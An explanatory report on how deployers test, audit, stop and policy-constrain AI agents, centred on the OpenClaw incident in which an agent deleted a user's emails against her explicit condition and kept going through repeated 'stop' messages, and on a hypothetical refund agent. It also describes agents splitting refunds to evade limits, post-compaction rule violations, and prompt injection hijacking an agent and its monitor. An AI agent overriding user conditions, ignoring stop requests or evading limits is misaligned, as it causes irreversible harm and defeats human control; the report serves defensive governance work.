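# Testing, auditing, stopping and policy-constraining AI agents: what operational control of a deployed agent requires

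## What it means to control a deployed agent

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Companies and private users let agents answer customers, pay refunds, edit files and send email, often with nobody reviewing each step. Operational control is the practical ability of the people responsible for an agent to test it, check what it did, stop it, block a particular action and hold it to a policy. Responsibility is split between the provider, who supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer, who puts it to work and answers for its use.

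An incident in February 2026 shows how that ability can fail even when the user is an expert. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions through a chat app. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described on his weblog covers three minutes of that evening. Yue asks what is going on, then types "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", while commands to trash old mail keep running. She stopped the deletions by running to the Mac mini and killing every process the agent had started.

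According to Yue, whom the Hindustan Times quoted in *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation, and the compressed version left out her condition. The public account rests on her posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the whole episode as her report.

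### An instruction and a control

OpenClaw had a working stop command, but Yue's message, "STOP OPENCLAW", had one word too many. A later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the older list of stop phrases was stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The program ignored capitals but ended the run only if the entire message matched a phrase on the list. Yue's message did not match, so it presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation. The code change is undated, but two of the phrases it added are nearly identical to Yue's. Her third phrase, "do not do that", still failed to trigger a stop after the change, but OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists it too.

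A message saying only "stop" from Yue's phone should have ended the run, though The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reported that she had no simple remote kill switch. A switch that works only for someone who knows the exact word is not much use in an emergency.

"Stop" and "Do not do that" went into the same chat box, but only "Stop" is a control, meaning that it works whether or not the agent complies. Ordinary code detects it and ends the run without consulting the model. "Do not do that" is an instruction for the model to take into account, and the model may not follow it, however firmly it is worded. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) similarly argues that a written instruction makes a bad action less likely but does not block it if the model produces it anyway.

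### How an agent works

A hypothetical retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 customer cases a day and pays 800 refunds averaging $60, for a total of $48,000. The retailer limits refunds to $200 each, $300 per customer per day, and $5,000 per hour across all customers.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model text containing the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model returns text. If that text names a tool, such as an order lookup, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. After a few rounds, the model returns text requesting a $60 payment. The harness then calls the payment service and presents a credential, a secret key that the service accepts as proof that the request comes from the retailer.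 The loop ends when the model returns a reply that doesn't request a tool.

The model only produces a request, such as one to move money, and other software carries it out. A deployer can therefore put a check between the request and the action. The steps taken so far make up the agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues stress that two runs on the same task may follow different paths, so nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance as they might approve a fixed script.

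Yue's instruction disappeared from the agent's memory. The block of text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long task nears it, most harnesses have a model summarise the history, then discard the original and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Some agents also keep notes in files that last from one task to the next.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox case in 100 sessions with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent then deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's condition. These results make Yue's diagnosis plausible but cannot confirm what happened on her machine.

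Compaction summaries tend to keep the goal of a task and lose the conditions attached to it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In logs of real users at work, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

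*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that, across seven models, the rate at which agents violated a stated rule rose from zero to 30% after their context was compacted once. The increase was mostly in violations of rules specific to one organisation. Violations of a $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points, but violations of a ban on disclosing a customer's Social Security number did not rise, because models refuse to do that even without being told. A refund limit is the same kind of rule as the spending limit.

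All this could be a memory fault that can be fixed by keeping the rule in the agent's context. Chen found no increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserves, or when the harness reinserted the rule after each compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) infers that rewriting the history causes the harm and merely shortening it does not, since agents solved as many tasks when placeholders replaced old tool output. That inference looks weak because the experiment counted solved tasks, not surviving rules, and, as Salle and colleagues point out, it left the original task prompt in place throughout.

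Keeping the rule in the model's context takes little effort and is worth doing, but the rule is still an instruction that the model can fail to follow. When Wang and colleagues restated the user's condition straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. Chen found no violations in his trials, but the confidence interval for the violation rate in his larger run extends to 1.4%. If 80 customers a day pressed the refund agent for more than its limits allow, at that rate it would overpay about one of them daily, and nobody could predict which. A check in the payment code that compares the amount with $200 may contain a bug, but its result does not depend on what was in the model's context.

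### Five controls

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives an early list of seven such controls: evaluating whether an agent suits the task, limiting its actions and requiring approval, setting its default behaviour, making its activity legible, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to interrupt it. The paper is now mostly of historical interest. It dates from the time of GPT-4 and ends its discussion of each control with open questions. It also groups default behaviour, which a developer instils by training or prompting, with shutdown, which ought to work when training and prompting have failed.

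Five controls cover the operational part of that ground, and they differ most usefully in when they act.

| Control | When it acts | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before use, and again after a material change | Staff play a customer who demands $250 and see whether the money leaves |
| Denying a state transition | Before one particular action takes effect | The payment service rejects a $250 refund |
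| Enforcing a policy | Before every action, for as long as the agent runs | Software compares each proposed refund with all three limits |
| Stopping | During operation | A supervisor cuts the agent off from payments |
| Auditing | Afterwards | An outsider to the team matches last month's refunds with the records |

A material change is a change to the model, instructions, tools or limits that could alter the agent's behaviour. A state transition is a change that an action would make to the world or to a record, such as a refund paid or a file deleted. A policy is a machine-checkable rule about which actions are allowed in which circumstances. A policy engine is software outside the agent that checks actions against policies.

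Denying a transition is different from enforcing a policy, though the two are easy to confuse because policy engines usually produce denials. A clerk can refuse one odd-looking refund without a written rule. A policy can also cover more than the current action. Two $180 refunds to the same customer each pass the $200 limit but together break the $300 limit, so checking the second requires a record of the first. Plain access control cannot enforce the $300 limit because it determines only whether the agent may use the refund tool. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another gap, in which permission to use a tool remains valid after the reason for a particular decision has lapsed, for instance when the customer's bank has already returned the money.

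A denial also leaves the agent running. An agent refused a $250 refund may propose two payments of $125, which satisfy every limit the retailer has set. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a restriction can push an agent into actions nobody foresaw. Stopping the agent prevents this but also halts the day's legitimate refunds. The stop must also leave a safe state, in which the agent has stopped and nothing it left unfinished goes on doing harm.

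Testing happens before an action and auditing after it, so neither can stop an agent from deleting a particular email. Yue had in effect tested her agent for weeks, but on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. In an audit, someone who did not run the agent examines the records and controls, and they need better evidence than the agent's own account. When Yue asked OpenClaw about breaking her rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had restated the rule, so the reply is not evidence that the rule was in the model's context during the deletions. Shavit and colleagues had warned that asking an agent to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to produce invented reasons.

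Some requirements can't be checked before the agent acts. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts requirements by whether software can observe the relevant facts, reach a definite verdict and do so in time. The $200 limit meets all three conditions, but "treat customers fairly" does not, because unfairness shows up over thousands of cases. The retailer would do better to audit for unfairness than to write a rule that blocks refunds on a guess.

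### What every control needs

None of the five works without a point where a person or a program can observe the action or intervene in it. For the refund agent, that point is the call from the harness to the payment service. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) likewise places most checks where the harness dispatches a tool request, because the action can still be inspected there and has had no outside effect. A deployer may not have such a point. If the provider runs the tools on its own servers and reports only the results, the retailer can audit the agent's actions but cannot block them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its design depends on such a point more than on anything else outside its control, because no governance scheme can make an agent's software expose a point it lacks.

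Someone must also have the authority to act at that point, and have it when action is needed. Yue owned the machine and needed nobody's permission to kill a process. In a company, the supervisor who notices a run of strange refunds at two in the morning may be unable to revoke the payment credential, while the engineer who can is asleep. Taking three hours to reach the engineer by phone would cost up to $15,000 at the hourly limit. The question of authority also arises for software. *The AI Intervention Layer*, from ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, distinguishes two things a system should establish about any request: who made it, and whether that person or agent was permitted to make it.

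The last requirement is independence from the agent. Many agents come with internal guardrails, which are checks that run inside the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues class these as self-regulation, since an agent that can write code could in principle write code to bypass them, and nobody can update or audit them separately. After the deletions, OpenClaw saved Yue's condition as a "hard rule" in MEMORY.md, its own notes file. That may well help the rule survive the next compaction, but the agent can edit the file, and the rule works only if the model follows it. Killing the processes was not fully independent of the agent either, because OpenClaw could run commands on the same Mac mini, and an agent with that power could be set up to restart itself.

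Some readers advised Yue to have a second OpenClaw watch the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. But the second copy would read the same large inbox and run into the same context limit. Shavit and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a malicious message hijacks both an agent and its monitor because both read it. A counter in the payment service that refuses payments beyond $5,000 an hour avoids both problems because it reads no messages.

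## Deciding what the agent may reach and who answers for it

A payment service can limit the refund agent only if it can distinguish the agent's payments from everyone else's. So before writing any rules, the retailer has to find out which agents it runs, give each agent its own identity, put a person in charge of each one and decide what each may reach. Most of this is ordinary access management, which many companies do badly for their human staff.

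### Finding the agents and naming an owner

Employees can start agents without telling anyone. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people running agents on their own machines under their own logins. Such an agent can reach whatever the employee can reach and is hard to add to a central list. Some agents also start sub-agents.

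Asking managers which agents they use will miss some. It is probably better to list every credential that the payment service, order database and mail server accept, then trace each one to a person or program. A credential that nobody can explain may belong to an unlisted agent. Even if it belongs to nothing, it is dangerous, because an agent trying to finish its task may find and use it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that operators keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed. Refusing access gives staff a reason to register their agents, but it does not stop an agent that uses an employee's login, because that login is legitimate.

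The agencies also want company policy to state who owns the risk and who answers for errors. For the refund agent, the head of customer service is a better choice than the engineer who maintains it, because she knows which refunds are reasonable and the losses come out of her budget. She should approve each permission the agent gets. Someone on every shift also needs the power to withdraw those permissions without waiting for the engineer.

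### Why a shared account fails

Suppose the refund agent logs in to the payment service as "support", an account that ten clerks already use. If an auditor later finds odd refunds, the payment records will show only that "support" paid them. The agent's own log may help, but it can't prove that a clerk didn't make a particular payment. The records lack non-repudiation, the security term for evidence strong enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it.

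Stopping the agent also becomes harder, because revoking the "support" credential to stop it locks out the ten clerks, who would otherwise take over its cases. A supervisor who has no other way to stop the agent may well hesitate, and each hour of delay can cost up to $5,000.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. NIST adds that this identity should be tied to the person or system operating the agent, so a payment record can show that the refund agent acted for customer service. If several agents shared one identity, the problem would return, and anyone who stole their key could pose as any of them.

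### Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task requires. The refund agent needs to look up an order and request a refund, but not to change a customer's stored card or issue gift vouchers.

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an API key, a secret string that often gives access to everything a service offers and stays valid for months. Anyone who steals the key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish the thief from the agent. According to NIST, people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

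A safer credential is a token that works for one service, permits a few actions and expires within minutes. OAuth 2.0, an established standard for delegating access, supports tokens like this. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

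Under the retailer's limits, a thief with a refund-only key that stays valid for 30 days could take $5,000 an hour for 720 hours, or $3.6 million. A token that expires after ten minutes would limit the theft to $5,000, or $10,000 if the hourly counter resets during that time. If the token covers a single refund on a single order, the thief could take at most $200. These figures assume that the payment service enforces the limits. If the agent holds a general payment key and the service applies no limits, the thief can empty the account.

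Making tokens expire quickly protects against theft but does little about an agent that someone has misled, because the agent can keep requesting new ones. The software that issues tokens should check facts the agent can't invent, such as whether the case is open and whether the order belongs to that customer.

It should also check permissions each time the agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent whose operator reviews permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent continues to act on the old approvals, and the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

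Least privilege is fairly easy to work out for the refund agent because its job is narrow. It is harder for a general assistant like Yue's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. If the grant is too tight, the agent keeps failing or asking for more access, and if it is too loose, it does little to restrict the agent. The six agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with controls on each handover. That looks like the best available answer, though the added handovers can themselves go wrong.

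### The confused deputy

An agent can misuse its authority even if nobody steals a credential. In one of the agencies' examples, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access to every file. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete them, but the deletion goes through because the system checks only the agent's permissions.

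Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The refund agent is constantly exposed to this risk because it can call the payment service, which customers can't, and it decides what to request by reading their messages. A customer could supply a stranger's order number and ask for the refund to go to a new card. If the payment service checks only whether the agent may pay refunds, it will send the money to that card.

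The service also needs to check the customer's authority. The account that opened the case should match the account on the order, and the refund should go to the card used for the purchase. The harness should take the customer's identity from the login session, because the model's text may repeat a false claim from the customer's message. These checks won't catch a customer who lies about her own kettle, because she is entitled to make a claim, and a human clerk might believe her too.

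The problem gets worse when programs pass requests along a chain. In another of the agencies' examples, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. If the agent has a separate identity, an auditor can see which agent acted, but not who induced it to act. NIST points to work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry information about the original authorisation through the whole chain, so that each handover can narrow the authority.

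### What the refund agent could do at worst

Before granting access, the retailer can ask what would happen if the agent misused every permission at once. The table assumes that the agent handles its usual 2,000 cases and that the payment limits hold.

| System | What the agent needs | Worst result in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Order and delivery records | Read the order in the open case | Exposes the orders in 2,000 cases |
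| Payment service | Request a refund to the original card | Pays $120,000 in wrong refunds |
| Email | Reply to the customer in the open case | Sends false messages in 2,000 cases |
| Case notes | Add a note | Misleads clerks and other agents about 2,000 cases |

The $120,000 is 24 hours at $5,000 an hour, two and a half times the normal daily total of $48,000. The other two payment limits don't lower it, but the agent would have to make at least 600 payments to at least 400 customers to reach it. If refunds can go only to the original cards, the money reaches real customers and the retailer may recover some of it.

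Some of the worst outcomes require two permissions together. An agent that can read any order and pay any card can steal by using strangers' orders, and one that can read any record and email any address can leak the whole customer database. A reviewer who checks each permission separately could miss both risks. Limiting the agent to a card and email address set in advance removes most of this danger and adds little work, since a clerk can handle the occasional customer whose card has expired.

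The agent should not be able to raise its own limits, extend its own access or write to the audit trail, the protected record of its actions. The $120,000 is a real maximum only if these restrictions are in place. The owner can then accept or reject that figure before the agent starts work.

### How far official guidance goes

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A literal reading would probably rule out the refund agent, which moves $48,000 a day and reads customers' records. But the same guidance recommends human approval and temporary credentials for high-impact actions, so it seems to allow agents some role in them. It also recommends expanding access in phases, which suggests that the refund agent could start by drafting refunds for clerks to pay. The guidance collects sensible security practices,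 but its scenarios are hypothetical and it doesn't measure how much any of the controls reduces harm.

NIST's project aims to speed up adoption. It began in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which is mostly questions and candidate standards. The paper focuses on agents inside a company and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

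Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with three co-authors, followed on 27 October and set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also call for keeping what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

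A practice guide with laboratory-built examples is still to come. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) For now, deployers can use mature standards for many of the parts, but NIST has no finished example of how to put them together.

### Agents bought from a provider

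A retailer that builds its own agent on a rented model controls the harness, the tools and the credentials, but mostly has to take the model on trust. If it buys a finished agent, the provider may run the harness as well, and the retailer may see little more than a settings page and a list of completed cases.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented how much the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose. They started with 95 candidates and selected publicly available products that could act with limited supervision and either attracted substantial public interest or came from a major developer. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, up to the end of 2025. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

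Safety was among the least documented subjects. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries for agents sold to businesses and 44% of those for chat products. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model, though a case study in the same paper counts two. A report on the model alone gives little evidence of how the agent will behave once it has tools and a payment credential.

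Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 had no usage monitoring or only warned users who reached a usage cap. For many business products, the researchers could not tell whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, the same problem that shared accounts create.

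These counts describe public documents, and the researchers did not test the products. A provider may give paying customers unpublished information, and a documented stop command may not help in an emergency, as Yue found. The Index leaves out single-purpose products, so an agent that handled only refunds would not have qualified. Many of the products have probably changed since the end of 2025. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a well-known product comes with evidence of safety.

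With HubSpot Breeze, for example, responsibility is split between HubSpot and its customers. A customer builds an agent by filling in templates, chooses its tools and decides whether its actions need approval, while the platform selects the model automatically. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the platform's security, but gives no method or results. HubSpot and the customer can each plausibly blame the other when something goes wrong because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform's maker can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model's behaviour.

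A contract can close some of these gaps. The retailer should have the right to a complete record of tool requests and results, delivered as the agent works, so that an auditor doesn't depend on the provider's summary. The retailer also needs notice of any material change, with time to test the new version before it goes live. Otherwise the provider could replace the model, and the retailer's earlier tests would be little evidence of how the agent now paying refunds behaves. The contract should permit the retailer's own tests, including simulated attacks, and require the provider to report incidents at other customers that could recur at the retailer. It should also settle who pays when the agent makes a wrong refund within its limits.

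A company that deploys an agent should have the right to stop it without waiting for the provider. There is a precedent in algorithmic trading, where a broker keeps exclusive control of its limits and a firm can secure the right to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large software company, but it can still withhold its general payment key and issue one that pays only refunds, enforces the $5,000 hourly limit and stops working when revoked.

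## Writing rules that a machine can enforce

A $200 limit on refunds is almost enforceable as written, because software can compare two numbers. "Do not leak customer data" is harder to enforce, because before a mail server can check for violations, someone has to decide what counts as customer data, what counts as leaking it, and which of the agent's actions could leak it.

### From an obligation to a rule

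*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* breaks a rule into seven parts. A rule might let the refund agent (who acts) send an email (the action) that draws on customer records (what the rule protects) only if the records belong to the recipient (the condition). Otherwise the software would block the email (the decision) and log the recipient, the records and the decision (the evidence). The head of customer service (the owner) would be responsible for the rule.

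The rule is much narrower than the obligation. If a thief has taken over a customer's account, the rule lets the agent send the thief the customer's address. The paper warns that a translation can reduce a broad requirement to a misleading heuristic, so the owner should know what the rule leaves out before accepting it.

To check the condition, software must know what the agent read before it wrote the email. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a tool called FORGE that tracks which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. Its users write rules in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. One of the paper's rules reads:

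```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside the company if the action carries sensitive data and untrusted text has influenced it. The labels for sensitive data and untrusted influence pass from each step to the steps that depend on it, so FORGE counts an email that depends on a summary of a secret file as carrying the secret.

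The retailer can't copy this rule. Every case begins with a message from a customer, which is untrusted text, and needs an order record, which is sensitive, so the rule would block every reply. A version that compares the customer with the recipient would work better:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CarriesDataOn(a, c), not SentTo(a, c).
```

This rule blocks any email that carries data on customer *c* to anyone else. FORGE treats everything an agent has read as a possible influence on what it does next. If the agent handles all its cases in one long conversation, the rule will block every email starting with the second customer's. The rule is therefore usable only if the harness starts a new conversation for each case.

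The rule also covers only the actions that someone has labelled as sending. Schneider warned in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a rule's author must find them all. For example, the refund agent could put a stranger's address in a case note that the customer can read, or in the payment description on her bank statement.

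FORGE's guarantee depends on the policy expressing what its author meant. FORGE can translate plain language into Datalog, and *STAGE* (2026) describes ToolGuards, which turns policy documents into code that checks tool calls. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats verifying such translations as an unsolved problem. Someone who knows the refund business should read the finished rule and test it on cases where she already knows the right answer.

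### Which obligations to turn into rules

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* offers six criteria for deciding whether software should enforce a requirement while the agent runs. The table applies them to two of the retailer's obligations.

| Criterion | A rule suits the case if | "Don't email one customer's data to another" | "Treat customers fairly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Prevention must come before the action | Harm occurs when the email leaves | Harm emerges over many cases |
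| Observability | Software has the facts beforehand | It knows the recipient and the records | It lacks most of the context |
| Determinacy | The rule is crisp | Mostly | No agreed line |
| Judgment | Little is necessary | Little | A great deal |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Nobody can unsend an email | The retailer can often pay later |
| Evidence | A log can show what happened and why | Yes | Ambiguous |

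The paper calls these criteria heuristics, gives them no weights, and applies them only to an invented purchasing agent. In that example, a requirement that a person approve purchases above €5,000 scores high and a requirement that supplier rankings be fair scores low, and few readers would dispute either score.

The harder cases meet only some of the criteria. Timing and reversibility determine how much the deployer needs a check before the agent acts, while the other criteria mostly determine whether software can perform that check. A threat in an angry customer's message, for example, may call for an immediate, irreversible decision that no precise rule covers. The paper assigns ambiguous, high-impact decisions to a person. The deployer can also remove the tool that makes the harm possible, which is often easier than writing a clever rule about its use.

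### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for rules of this kind. For each rule, software computes

p = π(A, P, s, Σ)

where A is the agent's identity, P is its path so far, s is the action it proposes and Σ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains. The result p is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the action would break the rule. The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then repeat the calculation and get the verdict that the software gave at the time.

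The refund agent's rules need different inputs:

| Rule | Agent | Path | Proposed action | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this agent may request refunds | Identity | | Type | |
| No refund above $200 | | | Amount | |
| No refund before an order lookup | | Earlier lookups | Type | |
| No more than $300 per customer per day | | | Amount, customer | Customer's refunds that day |
| No more than $5,000 per hour | | | Amount | All refunds that hour |

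The first rule is ordinary access control, which Kaptein and colleagues treat as a special case of their function. The rule returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, ignoring the path, the details of the action and the shared record. Checking the $300 limit requires more than the type of action. Even the path isn't enough, because another copy of the agent may have issued the customer's earlier refund while handling a different case.

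A prompt doesn't fit the formula, because it doesn't compute a verdict on a proposed action. The paper's abstract calls prompts a special case, but its formal argument correctly concludes that they are "not a case at all".

To combine several rules, the paper uses

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

as the probability that the action breaks at least one. With yes-or-no rules such as the refund limits, v is 1 if any rule returns 1, and otherwise 0. Fractions are more troublesome. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give v = 0.65, so the software might stop an action that no single rule found very suspicious. The formula is also exact only if the risks are independent. If several rules respond to the same fact, it counts that fact several times.

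Nobody yet knows how well such probabilities would work, and the paper reports no experiment. Its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the authors work. The implementation's scores measure severity and haven't been calibrated against real violations. The paper predicts that most useful rules will be yes-or-no thresholds anyway. For the refund agent, the retailer can use the general form to work out what information each rule needs, without using the probabilities.

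### Limits that add up

Suppose a customer demands $900 and the agent splits the sum into five refunds of $180. With only the $200 limit in place, all five pass and the retailer loses $900. The daily limit applies to each proposed refund plus what the customer has already received that day. The first refund brings the total to $180 and passes. The second would bring it to $360, so the payment service refuses it and refuses the other three for the same reason.

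The agent could still propose $120 and reach exactly $300. If it pays $180 and then $120 each day, it will have paid out the full $900 by the end of the third day, so the daily limit only slows the loss. A better rule for this case is that total refunds on an order may never exceed its price, so refunds on a $60 kettle would stop at $60. The software then has to keep a record of every refund on that order for as long as the customer can claim.

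*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses daily limits that keep a separate counter for each recipient and take the date from a trusted clock. If the limit resets at midnight, a customer could receive $300 at 23:50 and another $300 at 00:10. A rolling window, which adds up the refunds from the previous 24 hours whenever the agent proposes a new one, prevents this. Under either method, a person with two accounts can still exceed the limit, because each account has its own counter.

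Timing causes another problem when several copies of the agent work at once. Suppose two copies handle separate cases from the same customer, and each proposes $180. Both checks read a total of zero, both pass, and the customer receives $360. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation. The verdict was correct when the software gave it, but the facts changed before the payment went through. In their example, a team has spent nine of its ten daily credits. Two agents each transfer one credit from different accounts, bringing the team's total to eleven. A database may not detect the conflict, because the transfers touch different accounts.

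Locking the whole system during each check and payment would prevent this, but unrelated actions would have to wait for each other. The payment service can instead reserve the money by checking the total and adding the $180 in one indivisible operation. It then pays, and subtracts the $180 if the payment fails. Peng and Wu built a more general version, in which the policy's author writes the limit and separate software protects the records the limit depends on. Their prototype prevented stale authorisations that simpler designs let through. The tests used scripted requests without a language model, but that matters little here because the fault doesn't depend on what the model writes.

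Even the crude lock would be enough for the refund agent, since 800 refunds a day is about one every two minutes. Kyvvu's engine is poorly suited to enforcing a limit on money because it lets copies of the shared record differ briefly and, as Kaptein and colleagues concede, may miss violations when many agents act at once.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Careful wording does not make every rule enforceable. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it.

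The $300 limit is a safety property. The refund that takes the total past $300 breaks it, and the monitor can stop that refund. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

A monitor that works by halting the agent can't enforce the rule "Every customer who returns a kettle eventually gets her money". However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay her tomorrow, so there is no step at which the rule is definitely broken, and halting the agent would only prevent it from paying. A deadline such as "within 24 hours" gives the violation a definite moment, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because, as Schneider points out, stopping a program doesn't stop time from passing. The retailer can enforce the deadline only by other means, such as an alarm that sends overdue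 refunds to a clerk.

Taken strictly, "do not leak customer data" is also outside the limit, because whether an email reveals a fact depends partly on what the agent would have written if the fact had been different, and a monitor observes only what the agent did write. The Datalog rule avoids this problem by being stricter than the obligation. It blocks any email that might have drawn on a stranger's record, so it will block some harmless emails that reveal nothing about her.

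A monitor that can suppress or insert actions can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata. They can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete, much as databases handle transactions. If every payment must come with a confirmation, the monitor holds the payment until the program requests the confirmation, then releases both.

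A monitor often can't delay an agent's actions until it sees what happens next. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then see how the recipient replies. Ray proves a related result for a gate that must decide on each irreversible action as the agent proposes it. Such a gate can't enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", because it can't reverse a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate substitute one action for another doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

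The retailer can avoid much of this by replacing the separate payment and email tools with one that pays the refund and queues a confirmation email. The model then can't skip the second step, although someone still has to make sure the email goes out.

Even edit automata have limits, for example in enforcing a rule that every case the agent opens must eventually close. With hundreds of overlapping cases, there may never be a moment when all of them are closed, so a monitor that released only complete series of actions might hold everything back for ever.

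An agent can follow every rule that software enforces and still fail to do its job. For example, an agent that never pays anyone satisfies all three refund limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime monitors as the most practical method with demonstrated safety gains, but finds that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

### Conflicts and exceptions

A deployer with dozens of rules will find that some conflict. FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, it uses the deployer's chosen default, which for payments should be to refuse. Schneider's monitors combine similarly, so that together they reject anything that any one of them rejects. Different people can therefore write rules separately, and a new rule never permits something that an existing rule denies.

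This settles conflicts between permissions and denials, but not between a denial and a duty. Suppose a customer returns a $450 coffee machine within the return period. The $200 limit blocks the refund, but the retailer still owes her the full price. Splitting the payment would take two days under the $300 daily limit and teach the agent to get around its controls. The rule should instead send the case to a clerk authorized to pay more.

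Rules that sound sensible individually can also deadlock. If one requires the agent to email the customer before it pays a refund, and another requires that email to quote the payment's reference number, the agent can never pay a refund. Being able to find such mistakes with software is a good reason to keep the rule language simple. Ray proves that in a sufficiently expressive language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. He also describes a restricted language in which a program can, and which still covers limits per recipient and bans on sending after a customer withdraws consent.

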